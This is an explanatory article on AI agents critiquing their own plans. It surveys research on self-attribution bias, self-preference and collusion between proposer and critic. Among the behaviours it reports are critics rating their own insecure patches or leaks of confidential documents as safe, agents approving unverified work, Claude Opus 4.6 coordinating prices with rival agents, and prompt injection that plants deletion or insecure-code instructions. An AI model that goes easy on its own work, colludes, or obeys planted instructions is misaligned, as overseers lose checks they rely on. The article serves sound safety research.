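# Collusion in self-critique: when an AI agent reviews its own plans, and what adversarial critics can do about it

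## How a language-model agent reviews its own plan

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing and running code, sending messages and reacting to the results. Some of these steps are hard to undo, so developers often have an agent write a plan, criticise it and fix it before acting. The same practice has spread to code, essays and answers to questions. Its value depends on whether a model will look for flaws in what it has just produced.

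A plan review has three roles. The proposer writes the plan, code or answer, the critic looks for faults in it, and the judge then decides whether the plan goes ahead. One model can hold two or all three of these roles, and in "self-critique" the same model is both proposer and critic. The judge can be a person, a model or an ordinary program. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can look over the results, a separate evaluator can check after every turn whether a stated goal has been met, or a script can keep the agent from stopping until the tests pass. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, however, the agent can stop anyway after the script has blocked it eight times in a row.

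### One round of review

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent drafts this plan:

1. On Monday evening, e-mail customers that the service will be down the next morning.
2. On Tuesday morning, stop the service and write a backup of the database.
3. Load the backup onto the new server.
4. Delete the old copy.
5. Test the backup and restart the service.

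The plan has a fatal fault because the deletion in step 4 comes before the test in step 5. The new server got its data from the backup, so if the backup is incomplete, the new server has the same gaps, and no complete copy exists after step 4. The choice of Tuesday is a minor fault, because more customers will notice an outage on a working day than on a Sunday.

The agent now reviews its plan and writes that customers should hear about the outage earlier. It changes step 1 to give them a week's notice and leaves the rest as it was. The plan then goes to a manager, who sees that the agent raised an objection and dealt with it, and approves the plan.

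Draft, critique, revision and decision make up the loop. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote it down compactly. Let M be the model, x the task, yₜ the draft after t revisions and fₜ the feedback on that draft:

- Draft: y₀ = M(instruction to write, x)
- Critique: fₜ = M(instruction to criticise, x, yₜ)
- Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(instruction to revise, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Every line uses the same model, M, with a different instruction and accompanying text. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or until the feedback contains a signal to stop. When the feedback ends the loop, the stopping decision comes from the same model that wrote the output, and nobody else reviews the output before it is final.

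### Four arrangements

The review depends a good deal on what the critic gets to read. A model's *context* is all the text available to it when it produces its next words: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of the commands it has run. The model has only this text and what it retains from training to work from. A *turn* is one contribution to the conversation, either the user's or the model's.

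**Critique in the same turn.** The model writes the plan and its assessment in a single response. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that check their own actions, uses this kind of prompt to have a model generate a code patch for an issue and then rate the patch's correctness from 1 to 10. Our database agent would finish step 5 and go straight on to the remark about customer notices, with no message in between.

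In **critique in a later turn**, the model finishes its plan, and the user (or a program in the user's place) then asks for a review in a new message. The plan stays in the conversation as the model's own message, along with whatever led up to it. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives a typical request: "Review the change you just made. Did you miss anything?" A comment beside it warns that, with the earlier choices still in context, "agreement is the easy continuation".

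Giving the two roles separate instructions helps less than one might think if both read the same history. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model both edited and graded college application essays. Each role had its own standing instruction, but in some runs both read the same record of earlier rounds. As such a record grows, the instruction that distinguishes the roles becomes a smaller share of what the model reads.

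The same model can review the plan in a new conversation that contains the plan but not the exchange that produced it. Claude Code can do this with a *subagent*, a helper with its own context that sees only the code change and the criteria for judging it. Anthropic recommends this method, saying the model "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Some prompts also present the work as someone else's. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* suggests a prompt that attributes the change to "another engineer".

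A critic given a fresh context may lack relevant facts. If the company had mentioned earlier that the new server cannot take any data before Tuesday, a critic that sees only the five steps would not know this and might focus on the choice of day. Whoever sets up the review has to decide which facts to pass along, and can leave out ones the critic needs.

The critic can also be a different model, built by another developer and trained differently. In April 2026, GitHub added such a critic, called Rubber Duck, to the command-line version of its Copilot agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticised work done by Anthropic's Claude models, and in May GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing. Copilot can call the critic after drafting a plan, after a complicated piece of implementation, or after writing tests and before running them. GitHub expects the biggest gain at the planning stage, because everything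 later depends on the early decisions. It argues for using a different model family because a model reviewing its own work has the same training data, and therefore the same blind spots, as when it did the work.

Even with this separate critic, the main agent, which proposed the plan, still decides what to do about the objections unless a person steps in. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic reports its concerns and does not edit files. The main agent then takes the critique into account and continues.

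Real systems do not always fit one of the four. As described, Self-Refine's critique step uses only the task and the latest draft, so it is close to a fresh context, although people often cite it as the standard case of a model talking to itself.

A text's position in the conversation doesn't determine who wrote it. In *on-policy review*, a model reviews output it has just generated. In *off-policy review*, the output comes from elsewhere, as when a researcher pastes another model's plan where the reviewing model's own answer would be. Off-policy tests are convenient because every critic gets the same material, but they can mislead. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge actions more leniently when the conversation presents those actions as their own, mostly when the actions really are their own.

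### Where the practice came from and where it runs now

Self-critique took shape between December 2022 and March 2023. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it to produce training data at Anthropic. They gave a model a request for harmful help, such as breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then asked it in the same conversation to say what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite it accordingly. They repeated this with principles drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution", and trained a model on the final rewrites. Self-Refine also had models critique and rewrite their answers, but without the training. Across seven tasks its outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the same models' first attempts, though the gain in mathematics was close to zero. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, applied the idea to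 agents that try a task several times. One component acts, another scores the attempt, and a third turns the score into a written lesson that the agent reads before its next try. With this method an agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. In that result, a simple hand-written rule signalled that something had gone wrong if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a way to improve answers by using more computation at the time of answering.

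The most common use today is in programming. Developers submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which others can examine before it becomes part of the project. *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes how GitHub's agent runs security scans and a code review on its own code and tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request. GitHub mentions a session in which the agent noticed that its code for joining pieces of text was needlessly complicated and simplified it before a human saw it. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own agent.

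OpenAI does something similar with Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that the system automatically reviews every pull request inside the company and was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, although OpenAI trained it specifically for reviewing.

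Pull requests written by agents often have no recorded human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular projects. Only 39% had any recorded review, and for 59% of those, all the reviewers were agents. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI agents both write and review a pull request. They note that humans may also have taken part, because their data include only AI reviews. Neither paper measures self-critique in the strict sense, since the reviewing agent may be another company's product and may run on a different model.

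### Scores, and instructions that do not belong there

A critic often gives a score along with its comments, or instead of them. One use of these scores is *best-of-N*, in which the system generates N plans, has the critic score each, and keeps the one with the highest score. If one of eight versions of the database plan tests the backup first, best-of-N will select it only if the critic scores it above the other seven.

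Researchers commonly measure how well such scores separate good from bad with *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and 1 means that every good item outranks every bad one. Suppose a critic gives two sound plans 9 and 6 and two faulty plans 7 and 3. It ranks the sound plan higher in three of the four sound-faulty pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding two points to every score would leave it unchanged, even though more faulty plans could then reach a fixed pass mark.

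A reviewing model may also be exposed to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, hoping it will obey them as if they came from its user. A configuration file on the old server might contain an instruction for any migration tool to delete the source as soon as the export ends, which could be how step 4 got into the plan. To test a model's review in this situation, Khullar and colleagues inserted comments, supposedly from a project's maintainers, that were meant to steer the model towards insecure code. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed the comment, then asked it how risky the resulting patch was and whether to approve it.

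### Why developers expect it to work

People turned to self-critique because human attention is scarce. Bai and colleagues wanted to replace tens of thousands of human labels on harmful answers with a short list of principles. Trębacz and colleagues start by observing that agents now write more code than people can thoroughly check.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking a change can take less work than writing one. To write a correct change, a model often has to search widely, but to show that a change is wrong, it usually needs only a few good guesses and a way to test them. In the database example, the agent has to consider the backup, the new server, the downtime and the customers together to write a good plan, but it can find the fatal fault by comparing two adjacent lines. If checking is easier in general, a model could catch its own mistakes when it reviews a plan, and its reviewing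 would improve along with its writing as models get stronger. OpenAI's team expects the two to improve together, but it is also watching for signs that the model "learns to subtly game or avoid its own checks", which it says it has no clean way to measure directly.

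## What collusion means when one model holds both roles

The database agent recommended notifying customers earlier but left the deletion where it was. It may have been unable to detect the danger, or it may have been lenient because the plan was its own, when it would have detected the danger in anyone else's. Only the second is collusion, and most researchers who have defined the word had a different situation in mind.

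### The definitions in use

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that there is no universal definition, but that people generally mean secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. In 2023, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked for less. As Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, they started from three usual ingredients: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a joint benefit at a victim's expense. They kept only the joint benefit, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and because they did not want to assume that software has intentions. Write Uᵢ for the payoff of agent i. One pattern of behaviour, π′, is then collusive relative to another, π, if

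- Uᵢ(π′) > Uᵢ(π) for every colluder, and
- Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim,

with at least two colluders and one victim.

It is hard to say what payoff the database agent gets from approving its own plan. Rose and colleagues point out that this is a general problem, since nobody knows whether language models have coherent preferences, and a definition based on payoffs therefore reintroduces intention. They define collusion by actions instead. A group colludes if its members communicate and then take actions that the operator considers harmful, and the communication caused those actions, meaning that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without a certain message. Researchers often can't rerun events with a message removed, so Rose and colleagues fall back on a weaker definition, which requires only that communication and harmful action occur together.

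Both definitions require at least two agents. So does *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, which looks for a coalition that steers the group away from its assigned objective. Rose and colleagues explicitly exclude collusion between an agent and itself over time, though they think this may be worth modelling when an agent posts to a message board and later reads its own post. A model that reviews its own plan is in much the same position.

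A forum post, *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, offers a definition that fits self-critique better: an agent colludes when interaction with other agents leads it to depart from its assigned role. This definition doesn't require payoffs, secrecy or intent. The post counts harmful self-preference as collusion, where a model acting as judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. This case involves little interaction, since the judge only reads two texts, one of which it wrote in a separate run.

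Work on peer verification, in which agents check each other's work, measures collusion by counting collusive episodes. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, and Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, both use a game in which an agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner did it, but the log is too long to send. An episode is collusive if both agents accept anyway. This holds even if the work is good, as it usually was in Luo and colleagues' runs, because the agents approved something they had not checked. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a newcomer and stopped the reward, the remaining colluder often went on accepting unverified work, but no episode counted as collusive because the newcomer always refused. Self-critique has only one critic, so its measure of collusion should count that critic's own verdicts.

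### A working definition, and how to test for it

For self-critique, a critic colludes when three conditions hold:

1. Someone assigned it to find faults in the plan.
2. It does this worse than it can do it elsewhere.
3. Its relation to the proposer explains the shortfall.

The assignment comes from the forum post. The third condition adapts the causal requirement of Rose and colleagues, replacing the message with a relation. That relation may be that the critic and planner are the same model, that the critic has just written the plan, or that the two share a reward when the plan goes through.

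The definition suggests a test. Hold the plan fixed, change only who appears to have written it or what the critic gains from approval, and see whether the verdict moves. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the tester has to repeat each condition. Let d(a, g) be the share of runs in which the critic reports the fatal fault when the plan appears to come from author a and approval earns the critic g. Two differences matter:

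- effect of authorship = d(stranger, 0) − d(self, 0)
- effect of gain = d(self, 0) − d(self, g)

Suppose the database agent catches the early deletion in 18 of 20 runs when a stranger wrote the plan, in 7 of 20 when it wrote the plan itself, and in 3 of 20 when it also earns a point for every approved plan. Authorship then lowers the detection rate by 55 percentage points, and the reward lowers it by another 20. The 18 successes show that the agent can find the fault, and since nothing else changed between conditions, authorship and the reward must explain the drop. If the agent had caught the deletion in only 2 of 20 runs in every condition, the results would suggest that it was a poor critic, not that it was colluding.

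Khullar and colleagues ran the authorship half of this test by having models rate the same action when it appeared in the model's own turn and when it appeared in a user message. They distinguish the effect they measured from self-preference, where a model chooses between different outputs. Self-preference can be justified, since a stronger model often does write the better answer, but that doesn't justify different ratings for the same action.

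The test is easy to get wrong. A tester who moves the plan to a new conversation has to include the relevant facts. If the verdict changes, the tester still can't tell which version was right, because the critic may be too harsh on strangers' plans rather than too soft on its own. Using plans with known faults, or code that can be checked with tests, helps with this problem.

Cahyono found that pairs of agents that had never received a reward did not collude at all, but that pairs already colluding mostly carried on after being told that the reward had stopped. A tester who withdrew the reward from an experienced critic and saw the collusion continue might wrongly conclude that the reward had not caused it. The tester needs to compare that critic with one that never had the reward or no longer remembers it.

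A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. If the model recognises its own plan from the writing style, attributing the plan to "another engineer" may change very little, and the critic will be equally lenient in both conditions.

### Where the softness comes from

A critic can be too lenient because of *bias*, rating a plan more favorably because the plan is, or looks like, its own, even though it gains nothing by approving it. Self-attribution bias and harmful self-preference are both forms of this bias.

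*Reward* works differently because the critic has learned that it gets rewarded for approving. It may have learned this in training, which changes the model's weights, or from feedback that stays in its context. In the peer-verification game, agents follow the rule in the first episode and abandon it after repeated feedback that their refusals were wrong.

The third source is *deliberate strategy*, where a critic approves a plan because doing so furthers an aim it shares with the proposer. Researchers call such covert pursuit of a model's own aims *scheming*. Khullar and colleagues describe an earlier hypothesis that a model might decline to report an action as malicious once it infers that a copy of itself took it. Models have coordinated knowingly in other settings. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated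 businesses, that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Those agents were competitors, not a proposer and its critic, so the episode shows only that a model can pursue such a strategy.

In practice, the sources of collusion can overlap. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents that had begun colluding under a reward. In nine pairs, the agents had explicitly agreed in their chat to accept each other's work. In the other 36, one agent had privately relaxed the rule.

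Several other things can look like collusion to an outside observer. The table shows the pattern to expect from a critic that has just approved its own database plan.

| Why the critic approved | Same plan from a stranger | Approval never paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Objects | Still approves |
| Reward | Approves if that pays too | Objects |
| Deliberate strategy | Objects, unless it recognises the plan | Depends on its aim |
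| Justified approval | Approves | Approves |
| Incompetence | Approves | Approves |
| Shared error | Approves | Approves |
| Sycophancy toward a user | Approves if the user likes the plan | Approves if the user likes the plan |

A critic may approve a plan because approval is justified, because the critic is incompetent, or because it shares an error with the proposer. The record looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence. Approval is justified if the plan is sound and the critic has checked what it was supposed to check. An incompetent critic misses a given kind of fault in most plans, regardless of what the proposer got right or wrong. In a shared error, the proposer makes a mistake and the critic misses it for the same reason, such as a false statement in the material that trained them both. A critic with different training might catch that mistake.

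Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, whoever wrote the plan. This makes the comparison by Khullar and colleagues more convincing, because their neutral version put the action in the user's message. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, we would expect them to judge the action more leniently there, but they judged it more harshly.

### Hard cases

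Suppose the agent falsely believes that its backup software always checks a copy before reporting success, so the deletion in step 4 looks safe. The agent writes the plan and, as critic, approves it in good faith, just as it would if a stranger had written it. This is a shared error, and telling the critic to be tougher on itself won't help unless that leads it to question the belief.

The case changes if the belief comes from the proposer's own planning note that "the software has already verified the backup." A critic in a fresh context might never see the note and would then object to the deletion. That objection alone does not prove collusion, because the original critic had different information, even if that information was wrong. The tester should show the critic the same note under another engineer's name. If the critic now asks for proof, it had trusted the claim because it was its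 own, which is collusion. If it still believes the note, it is credulous but not colluding.

In a variant of this example, the company mentions early in the conversation that a hosting provider keeps a second, tested copy of the database. The critic in that conversation approves the plan, while a critic in a fresh context calls the deletion reckless. The verdicts differ greatly, but the lenient critic is right. Giving the fresh critic the information about the second copy should remove the difference.

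Another critic has instructions to approve plans only after reading the log of a successful test restore. It approves its own plan without the log. The backup is complete, and the company loses nothing. This is still collusion if the critic would have insisted on the log from anyone else, because the manager relied on a check that never took place, and next time the backup may be incomplete. The peer-verification studies count approvals of correct work for the same reason.

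The agent's opening request for earlier customer notice is harder to judge because it is valid and improves the plan. Counting objections would suggest that the critic is working. The agent has still colluded if it would flag the deletion in a stranger's plan but didn't flag it in its own.

Finally, suppose the manager writes that the plan looks excellent and has to go ahead on Tuesday, and the critic agrees. If the critic would agree just as quickly about a stranger's plan that the manager liked, the cause is sycophancy. If the manager wrote the plan, the user and the proposer are the same person, so flattering the user means going easy on the proposer. The definition then covers both, and the choice of word matters little. In self-critique, however, the model wrote the plan, so the tester can vary the author and the manager's opinion separately.

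### Does the word imply intent?

In everyday speech, collusion means conspiring with someone. A model that overrates its own plan has no accomplice and may not be doing so on purpose, so the word can seem both too dramatic and wrong.

The lack of a second party is the smaller difficulty with calling this collusion. A company that asks an agent to propose a plan and then criticise it has created two jobs with different duties, and it relies on one to check the other. If the critic serves the proposer instead of the judge, the company loses that protection, even when one model does both jobs. The milder term "conflict of interest" describes only the critic's situation, and a critic with such a conflict may still do its job well.

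The economic concept of *tacit collusion* helps with the question of intent. It describes firms that keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, each adjusting to what it expects the others to do. Cahyono cites pricing programs that learned by trial and error to keep prices high without communicating. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secret coordination in its definition of collusion, but accepts that such coordination can emerge from shared incentives or from agents adapting to each other without direct communication. The peer-verification game fits this pattern well, because each agent adapts to feedback that favours approval, and Luo and colleagues stress that "nothing requires an intent to deceive".

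The precedent fits only partly, because firms that collude tacitly profit from it, whereas a merely biased critic gains nothing from approving its own plan. The case for calling bias collusion rests on its results. Khullar and colleagues think the effect they found is unlikely to share its roots with the collusion of scheming monitors, but it has similar consequences, since in both cases a monitor rates an action more favourably when it recognises the action as its own. Their term, "collusion-like failures", is more careful. They conclude that ruling out scheming does not rule out these failures, and that finding one is not decisive evidence of scheming.

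The manager loses the database whether the critic approved the plan out of bias or to protect it on purpose, but the fix depends on which it was. Khullar and colleagues consider the bias they found relatively easy to avoid by moving the review to a new context. A critic that was protecting the plan on purpose might recognise the plan in the new context and approve it again.

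## Why a model is lenient with its own work

The database agent may have overlooked the early deletion simply because the plan was its own. Researchers test for this bias in two ways. Some show a model the same action twice, once as its own and once as material from elsewhere, and compare the verdicts. Others ask a model to choose between its own answer and another model's. The results need to be considered separately because a recent objection explains most of the effect found with the second method but barely applies to the first.

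### The same action in three places

The first effect is self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues looked for this bias in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They count ten models, though their list has eleven names. The newest are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

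They compared three formats: critique in a fresh context with the action in a user message (the baseline), critique in a later turn (which they call the previous-turn format), and critique in the same turn.

The main experiments drew on four datasets:

- Patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. The team picked issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so that mistakes would be common, and asked how correct each patch was.
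- The insecure patches described earlier, which models had written after following a planted comment.
- 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios. Half involve phishing or scam e-mails, and the rest include fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications.
- A simulated office in which an assistant handles company e-mail while under threat of replacement, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

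Only the computer-use scenarios are off-policy. In the other three datasets the models rated their own output.

### How the ratings moved

On the SWE-bench patches, the fresh-context critic's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, which means it misordered about one in every 100 pairs of passing and failing patches. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about 8 and 11 misordered pairs per 100.

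The drop in AUROC means that the model was more lenient toward some patches than others, since equal leniency toward all of them would have left the AUROC unchanged. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for patches that failed than for patches that passed. This is about the worst pattern a reviewer can have, because it is most lenient toward the patches whose faults it needs to catch.

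The baseline also shows that the model could tell good patches from bad ones when it read them in a new conversation, so ignorance can't explain why it did worse when the same patches appeared in its own turn. This is collusion by the definition in the previous section. But a baseline of 0.99 also suggests that these failures were easy to spot, unlike many real faults.

The shift can change the model's decisions. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. All of these patches contained a security flaw, so every extra approval was a mistake.

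In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

It is less clear which of the two self-attributing formats is worse. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest when the model acts and rates in the same turn, and the AUROC figures support this. But approval of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format. Developers have no good reason to think either format is safe.

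The effect appeared in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. It was weakest and least consistent on simpler questions that used material from elsewhere. When models judged ready-made essays on ethical dilemmas, only three of ten were more lenient on average if the essay was presented as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on a ten-point scale, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher.

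### What does and does not trigger it

Telling a model that it wrote something seems to have little effect on how leniently it reviews the work. Khullar and colleagues kept an insecure patch in the user's message and changed only whether it was attributed to the model itself, another model, or no one in particular. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. They dropped sharply only when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced.

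Some review tools tell the model that another engineer wrote the code, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that claim alone to help much. Most of the benefit seems to come from moving the code into a new conversation, where developers don't need to mislead the reviewer about who wrote the plan.

More reasoning did not reliably help either. Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much they allow. The team varied this allowance for Claude Sonnet 4 on the insecure patches and found no consistent change in the bias, though longer reasoning weakened it in some cases. Their explanation is that the system removes the reasoning before the next turn, so the conversation the model later reads differs slightly from the one in which it wrote the patch.

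Nobody has yet shown what causes the effect, but Khullar and colleagues offer several hypotheses, which the experiments don't distinguish between. They compare the effect to commitment in people, who tend to stand by a course of action because they started it, and they suspect that a model somehow recognises its own answer. They also suggest that training a model to behave as one coherent agent across a conversation makes it more useful, but may also pull its later judgments into line with its earlier actions.

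The tests were also short. A real agent may work through hundreds of steps and review a plan long after writing it, sometimes with only a summary of the early conversation left in its context. The bias could grow or fade under those conditions, which this study did not test.

### Why fixed examples overrate a self-reviewer

Teams usually test how well an agent reviews plans by measuring how often it correctly judges plans from a fixed set of good and bad ones. Such a test is off-policy because the agent didn't write the plans, even if the test presents them as the agent's own.

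Suppose a team has 100 bad plans from various sources. It pastes each into the conversation as though the agent had written it, and asks the agent for a score out of 10. The agent scores 95 of them below 6, so the team sets the pass mark at 6 and expects about 5 in 100 bad plans to pass. In use, the agent reviews plans it has just written, and it scores the bad ones two points higher. If 30 of the 95 would have scored between 4 and 6 in the test, they now pass too, and 35 in 100 bad plans get through. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the agent wrote none of the test plans.

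Khullar and colleagues report this gap for the SWE-bench patches. In the self-attributing formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the patches came from another model, but was 0.92 and 0.89, as given above, when they were the model's own. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewer also changed. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other.

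Better evidence comes from having the models rate one another's patches as well as their own. For each pairing of a rater with the model that wrote the patch, the team compared the baseline rating with the previous-turn rating. The gap appeared mostly when a model rated its own patches. If the self-attributing prompt simply made models more lenient in general, the gap should have been about as large for other models' patches.

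The weaker format is still tempting because a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to write. It also costs less than a fresh review, which has to process the plan again, because the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text. A team that uses this format can at least evaluate it properly by sampling plans that the agent has just produced and having tests or people grade them.

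### Self-preference and self-recognition

The older line of research is about *self-preference*, in which a model acting as judge picks its own answer over another model's too often, even though it isn't told who wrote each answer.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked a model's preference for its own text to *self-recognition*, its ability to tell that text from text written by others. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries of news articles at better than chance and also tended to prefer them. Models that the researchers trained to recognise themselves better showed more self-preference. The researchers proposed that a judge favours an answer partly because it recognises the writing as its own.

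A rival explanation doesn't require the model to recognise its own work. According to Khullar and colleagues' summary of work by Wataoka and others, models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by construction. If so, a judge would favour equally predictable text from another source just as much.

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, so researchers focus on harmful self-preference, where the judge's own answer is the worse one. To count these cases, they need questions with known answers.

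### Disguising the author

If recognition drives the preference, hiding the author should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Each model read a passage of about 4,200 words, answered a four-option question about it and gave a reason. A judge then compared two such answers, one right and one wrong, in both orders. The researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped.

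The larger models overrated their own answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it beat the other models 73% of the time, but the correct figure was 66% according to the answer key. The two smallest models underrated theirs. So the judges that were most accurate overall also lost the most accuracy when their own answer was wrong.

To disguise the judge's own answer, a separate model replaced only two words with synonyms. Thirty human raters compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals and found no difference in quality. Yet the judges rejected their own wrong answers more often after the change. Mistral Small did so in 33.5% of cases, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 in 32.2%, up from 28.8%. The synonyms affected verdicts much less when the same altered answers went to judges that had no answer of their own in the comparison.

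Despite these improvements, both judges still picked their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge had been right to prefer its own answer, the disguise raised accuracy for six of nine judges and lowered it for three, with DeepSeek-V3 losing 2.8%.

Next, Mahbub and Feng removed the differences in style altogether by having the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in its own words. Recognition and harmful self-preference both went up, although this change should have sharply reduced them. The judge apparently told the answers apart by what they claimed, and favoured the claim it agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this *shared belief*.

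A further experiment set a judge's preference for familiar reasoning against its belief about which option was correct. The researchers attached reasoning in the judge's own style to the competitor's correct option, and the competitor's reasoning to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger models became more inclined to choose the correct option when the reasoning beside it was in their own style, even though they had originally rejected that option. Neither influence can therefore be the whole explanation.

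Shared belief also complicates the evidence for recognition. Among the harmful cases, Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge labelling an answer as its own and preferring that answer. Recognition may cause the preference, but the correlation would also arise if a judge couldn't tell which answer was its own, and both labelled as its own and chose whichever answer it agreed with. Recognition also doesn't easily explain the results for Mistral Small, which identified its own answers only 8% of the time on the researchers' measure, yet chose its own wrong answer in nearly three quarters of the harmful cases.

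This limits how much disguising a plan's authorship can help in plan review. A developer could have another model reword the database plan before the critic reads it, which might make the critic somewhat less likely to favor the plan for its familiar style. But rewording would not help the critic catch a shared error, such as the false belief about the backup software, because the critic would hold that belief however the plan was worded, even in a fresh context.

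### Is it the judge's own answer, or just a hard question?

The cases that count as harmful are also all questions the judge got wrong. A model that can't solve a problem often can't tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by mistake, and might have voted for a wrong answer from any other source.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They begin with the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over a rival's, and define four quantities:

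- SP is the average of that probability over all questions.
- Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's answer really is the better one.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability on the questions where the judge deserves to win.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the average on the questions where it deserves to lose.

The overall vote is a weighted average of the last two, SP = Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. Bias is the amount by which the vote exceeds what the judge has earned, SP − Acc. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

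Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term is credit that the judge gave itself without earning it. The second is credit that it earned but withheld.

Take 100 questions on which the judge has the better answer 60 times, so Acc = 0.6. Suppose it gives itself an average of 80% of the vote on those 60 and 40% on the other 40. Then

- unearned credit = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- withheld credit = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
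- Bias = 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04

The judge looks nearly fair by the last figure, at 64 votes for 60 deserved wins, because its two errors mostly cancel out. But it still gave itself 40% of the vote on the questions it lost, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on ILSP.

As a control, the researchers take each question that the judge lost and find another model whose answer also lost to the same rival. They replace the judge's answer with that one and ask the judge to vote again. The question is just as hard and the substitute also deserves to lose, but the judge didn't write it. If the judge gave its own answer more support than it gives the substitute, authorship might explain the difference.

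Suppose the judge in our example gives the other models' losing answers 35% of the vote, compared with 40% for its own. The surplus is 5 percentage points. Of the 0.16 in unearned credit, the judge would have given 0.14 to any similar wrong answer. Only the remaining 0.02, one eighth of the apparent self-preference, is specific to its own answers.

### How much survives

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery's team and by Mahbub and Feng. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in their results table, the surplus is statistically significant in 28 and zero or negative in 21. In those 21, the judge was no more lenient toward its own losing answers than toward other models'.

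The paper uses 89.6% for two different quantities. In the abstract, it is the share of total self-preference found in the cases that remain significant. In the introduction, it is the average share of self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for, and the conclusion agrees, with 10.4% left over. The results table supports the introduction, since the average reduction is 89.6% over the 50 combinations that remain when the two news-summary datasets are excluded. With those datasets included, the average is 93.5%.

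So about a tenth of the earlier effect survives on average, but the average hides a good deal. It includes judges that preferred strangers' wrong answers, and these count as reductions of more than 100%. Among the 28 significant combinations alone, about a quarter of the original effect remains. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since picking out the significant results favours the large ones. A few cases show the range:

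| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Surplus over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
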